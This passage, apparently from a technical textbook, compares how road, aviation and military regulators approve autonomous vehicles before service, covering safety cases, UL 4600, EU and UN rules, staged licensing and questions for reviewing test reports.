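A developer and a regulator can agree on the length of a trial only if the law gives the regulator a say before the vehicle goes into service. For road vehicles, the law on this varies from place to place. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| Where | Who decides | Main evidence beforehand | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | the maker | the maker's own certificate | in force, with recalls afterwards |
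| California | the state's motor vehicle department | test miles and a safety case | in force; some of the 2026 rules still being phased in |
| European Union | approval authority of a member state | documents and scenario tests | in force; numbers capped except for automated parking |
| Parties to a 1958 UN agreement | approval authority of one party | safety management and a safety case | voted through, not yet in force |

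### The maker's certificate and California's permits

Under US federal law, as summarised in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, a vehicle can be sold for public roads only if its manufacturer certifies that it meets federal safety standards or has an exemption. These standards mostly cover brakes, lights, crash protection and the like, not how software drives. NHTSA usually steps in after vehicles are on sale, through investigations and recalls. This lets manufacturers improve their software quickly, but other road users may be the first to encounter a condition the developers missed. For example, NHTSA opened its investigation into Waymo vehicles hitting gates and chains after seven collisions.

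California adds its own permits, under rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial service. Light vehicles need 50,000 miles in each testing phase and heavy ones 500,000. Fifty thousand miles is a modest requirement, because a driver with the human crash rate in Waymo's comparison, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, has an 83 per cent chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

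The California DMV's deployment rule, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires test miles to cover the whole intended ODD. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles. If the campus shuttle qualified, it could drive them in about 450 hours. A team that began in June could then finish before the autumn leaves fell, so a strict reviewer would also ask for miles driven in November.

The maker must also list the conditions the vehicle can't handle reliably, describe what the vehicle does when it meets them, and certify that the vehicle is designed to be incapable of driving itself outside its ODD. The shuttle's developers could not honestly certify that while the ODD contains a grip limit the shuttle can't check.

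Once a vehicle is in service, its maker must report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size or the locations, speeds or weather in which it operates, as it did when it banned Waymo from freeways. A robotaxi company must also meet the requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new rules do not change those requirements.

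### European type approval

In the EU, an authority in one member state approves a vehicle design before the maker sells it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the requirements for driverless vehicles that operate in a fixed area, on a fixed route or in car parks, so it would cover the campus shuttle.

The regulation divides scenarios into nominal (ordinary traffic), critical, and those that involve failed components. Critical scenarios include unexpected conditions that are exceptionally unlikely, but the vehicle only has to handle those that are "reasonably foreseeable". After a collision, a developer could argue, for example, that wet leaves were not reasonably foreseeable, even though the groundskeeper knew about them.

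The vehicle must recognise the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), anticipate leaving it, and stop safely when it reaches a limit. The listed conditions include rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings, type of road and area, but not grip. The list is not exhaustive, and the regulation elsewhere mentions road surface as something a vehicle may need to respond to, but a shuttle team that worked only from the list would again miss the effect of leaves on grip.

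The vehicle must also diagnose its own faults. If a fault prevents it from driving, it must stop in a way that takes into account whatever braking and steering remain. The performance requirements do not mention two independent faults at once, so the test team has to propose those pairs of faults itself.

After a collision, the vehicle must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition. It may resume normal driving only when its own checks, an operator, or both have confirmed it is safe. Read literally, this rule could allow a pull-over like the one in which the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, because pulling over is one way to reach a minimal risk condition.

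The maker sets the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking into account accident data and the performance of careful human drivers. It must also manage safety throughout the system's life and report data from service. The EU also limits exposure more crudely, by capping registrations under its scheme for driverless vehicles at 1,500 per type per year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) allowed approval in unlimited numbers for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space.

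### A UN regulation waiting for January

News reports in June 2026 said the UN had adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes two votes in Geneva. Parties to a 1958 agreement, under which countries accept each other's approvals, voted unanimously for the rules. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement that has no such mutual recognition.

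After the votes, the rules still have to go through a treaty procedure before they enter into force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of draft Regulation No. 185, which will be adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. With 62 parties, 13 objections would block it. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027, although UN News (2026) expected the rules to be in force about a month after the votes. Until the regulation enters into force, no maker can obtain an approval under it.

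The guidance on applying the rules is also unfinished. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the UN forum may adopt it in March 2027.

In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair explains that the rules rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety management system is the maker's procedures for finding and controlling risks. The maker has to show that these procedures would find conditions nobody has listed, and that it will keep looking for them after launch. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology. That seems right, since nobody has yet used them to approve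 a vehicle.

### Aircraft

Aviation authorities certify an aircraft design before it carries passengers. For software, they accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard that assigns software to one of five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Levels closer to A require more checks. Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and test the code against the requirements. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the Airbus that landed at Warsaw, for example, they would have to show this separately for the load on each strut and for wheel speed.

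DO-178C covers some conditions that the requirements don't list through robustness tests, in which engineers give the software abnormal inputs, such as out-of-range values. But tests based on requirements can't reveal that a requirement is wrong, as one was for the software on Qantas Flight 72. The software level also depends on a correct hazard rating, and Boeing did not rate the hazard correctly for MCAS.

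Checking that tests run every line of code does not suit trained models well. The code that runs a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition in loops, so a few inputs can run every line. Those tests would reveal almost nothing about how the network responds to an unfamiliar input.

The European regulator, EASA, published a concept paper on machine learning in 2024. Under its proposals, applicants would define an operational design domain (ODD) for the trained part, show that the data cover it, test the model on separate data, and monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD during operation. In November 2025, EASA put a more formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, out for consultation. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguishes frozen models from ones that keep learning and favours starting with low-risk uses. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324,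 which was still a draft in 2025. A team should ask the authority which of these documents it accepts, because roadmaps and concept papers are not binding.

### Military systems

In defence, the buyer usually certifies the system. The US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 (December 2024) covers live-fire and operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational tests, military users operate the system in realistic conditions. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (2023) also requires evidence that the system works as expected against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area, it must break off or get further input from its operator. Software changes require regression tests.

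Preparing for an opponent is good practice for civilian systems too, because an opponent tries to create the conditions that the designers missed. Tate (2019), writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government, argues in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* that for dependability "the environment might as well be an adversary". Mud on a scanner blocks its information much as jamming would, and a picture of a road painted on a panel misleads a camera whether or not anyone meant it to.

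### The safety case and UL 4600

A safety case consists of claims, arguments for them and supporting evidence, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts it with a single bright-line measure of performance. Part of one for the shuttle might look like this:

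- **Claim:** the shuttle stops before any low obstacle on its loop.
  - **Claim:** its sensors detect the obstacle at 20 m. *Evidence:* track tests with props.
  - **Claim:** it can stop within 20 m if friction is at least 0.35. *Evidence:* the stopping formula and braking tests.
  - **Claim:** friction on the loop is always at least 0.35. *Evidence:* none.

The gap is obvious here, but it would be easier to miss in a document of several hundred pages, especially if the last line read "braking tests, July".

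UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, is a voluntary standard for the safety cases of driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. It lists many topics that developers must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe tests or pass marks. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to detect when a claim has stopped being true. A single stop in which the shuttle's wheels slipped at a friction of 0.3 would disprove the last claim above.

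The advantage of this route is its flexibility. No public list of tests would have included a remote operator giving a wrong answer about a school bus, but a safety case can include a claim about operators and evidence for it. A safety case can also address unknown conditions, with a discovery curve, results from hidden tests and an argument that the fallback will handle most of the rest.

The argument against safety cases is that the developer writes the argument and chooses the evidence, so a lot depends on the reviewer. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger. California's DMV may consult outside experts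 when it reviews a safety case, but the rule doesn't require it to.

### A public list of tests

The EU's requirements for automated valet parking cap speed at 30 km/h and list tests, each described in steps. In one test, a tester puts an object in the car's path in up to eight places, including behind a curve and at the top and bottom of ramps. The car has to stop before reaching the object and continue when the tester removes it.

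With a list like this, two laboratories can run the same test and compare the results. A small company knows what it has to achieve, and an authority can run the tests without understanding the software. The list also sets a minimum requirement that persuasive writing can't replace. China is adding standardised scenarios too. According to 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, they are part of a mandatory national standard that was awaiting approval in June.

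Developers can tune a car to a public list of tests. If they know that the ramp test puts the object within a metre of the point where the slope becomes constant, they may perfect detection there and never notice a blind spot three metres further on. The parking tests use the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object, so a manufacturer with poorer sensors could face an easier test.

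The authority can counter this because it sets the pass criteria and can require further scenarios within the ODD. If it keeps some of those scenarios secret until the day of the test, they serve as held-out tests. This makes results somewhat less comparable, because two makers may face tests of different difficulty.

### Permission in stages

Tate proposes evidence-based licensure, in which an authority permits a system to operate only within limits identified during testing. He compares it to a driving licence, which allows a person to drive a car but not a motorcycle or a large truck. The authority might also approve only certain combinations of people and machines. Testing would continue after release, without the usual divisions between development tests, acceptance tests and later reassessment.

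Campus officials could license the shuttle like this:

| Stage | Permission | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 m/s, dry daylight, attendant on board | hidden obstacle tests passed; every intervention by the attendant explained |
| 2 | same conditions, no attendant | fallback drills passed, including a call for help from every shuttle |
| 3 | 7.9 m/s, rain, leaves and darkness, attendant back on board | one full autumn, with results for each condition |
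| 4 | same conditions, no attendant | no fixed end; officials review the licence after every major change |

In California, an autonomous vehicle manufacturer that wants to change the operating limits of an existing permit normally needs an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles across the intended operational design domain (ODD).

Staged permission limits the harm if the evidence is wrong, and it produces evidence from real conditions that no test track can supply. Its main weakness is that experience in one stage may not apply to the next. A summer without faults would support stage 2 but provide little evidence about stage 3, which is why the attendant comes back. A long clean record also creates pressure to widen the permission, and withdrawing it becomes harder as passengers come to depend on the service. People on the street also take part in the trial without agreeing to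 it.

Tate hopes that an authority could be confident about a system even in untested situations if it knew that the system acts for the right reasons. Testers would need to know whether a vehicle hit a tree because it didn't detect the tree, detected but didn't recognise it, lacked the information that trees are solid, planned a bad path, or was avoiding something worse. This is excellent advice for logging test runs, but it is much harder to follow with an end-to-end model, which may have no perception step to log. Even a system that acted for the right reasons in every test may behave differently in situations that weren't tested.

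An authority can combine these routes, using a public list as the minimum, a safety case to cover what the list leaves out, and stages to limit the damage if the safety case is wrong.

### Questions for a test report

Suppose one developer reports that its controller passed all 400 tests. Another reports 31 failures in 400 tests. It fixed 28 and addressed the other 3 by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD). The second report is probably better evidence, because its tests were hard enough to expose failures. A reviewer can learn more by questioning both developers.

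| Question | Reason for concern |
|---|---|
| Which tests had the developers not seen? | none, or the same "hidden" tests as last time |
| Which failures did you find, and how serious were they? | only a pass rate |
| What did you change after each failure, and which tests did you repeat? | results from several software versions added together |
| How does the vehicle know that it has left its ODD? | a limit that no sensor or person checks |
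| Which assumptions did you not test, and why? | no list of assumptions |
| Which faults did you combine, in what order and how far apart? | one fault at a time |
| How many independent trials did you run in each situation? | one total for all situations |
| How many deliberately planted faults did your search find? | nobody planted any |
| Did you repeat simulated passes on the track, as well as failures? | failures only |
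| What did the vehicle do after it had stopped? | every run ends at the stop |
| What result in service would prove you wrong, and who would then withdraw the vehicle? | no measurement, or no name |

The reviewer should also pick a few tests on the spot and watch them, to check whether the report is honest. These are a poor substitute for the tests in the report, because five surprise tests have a 97 per cent chance of exposing a weakness that affects half of all situations but only a 23 per cent chance of exposing one that affects one in twenty.
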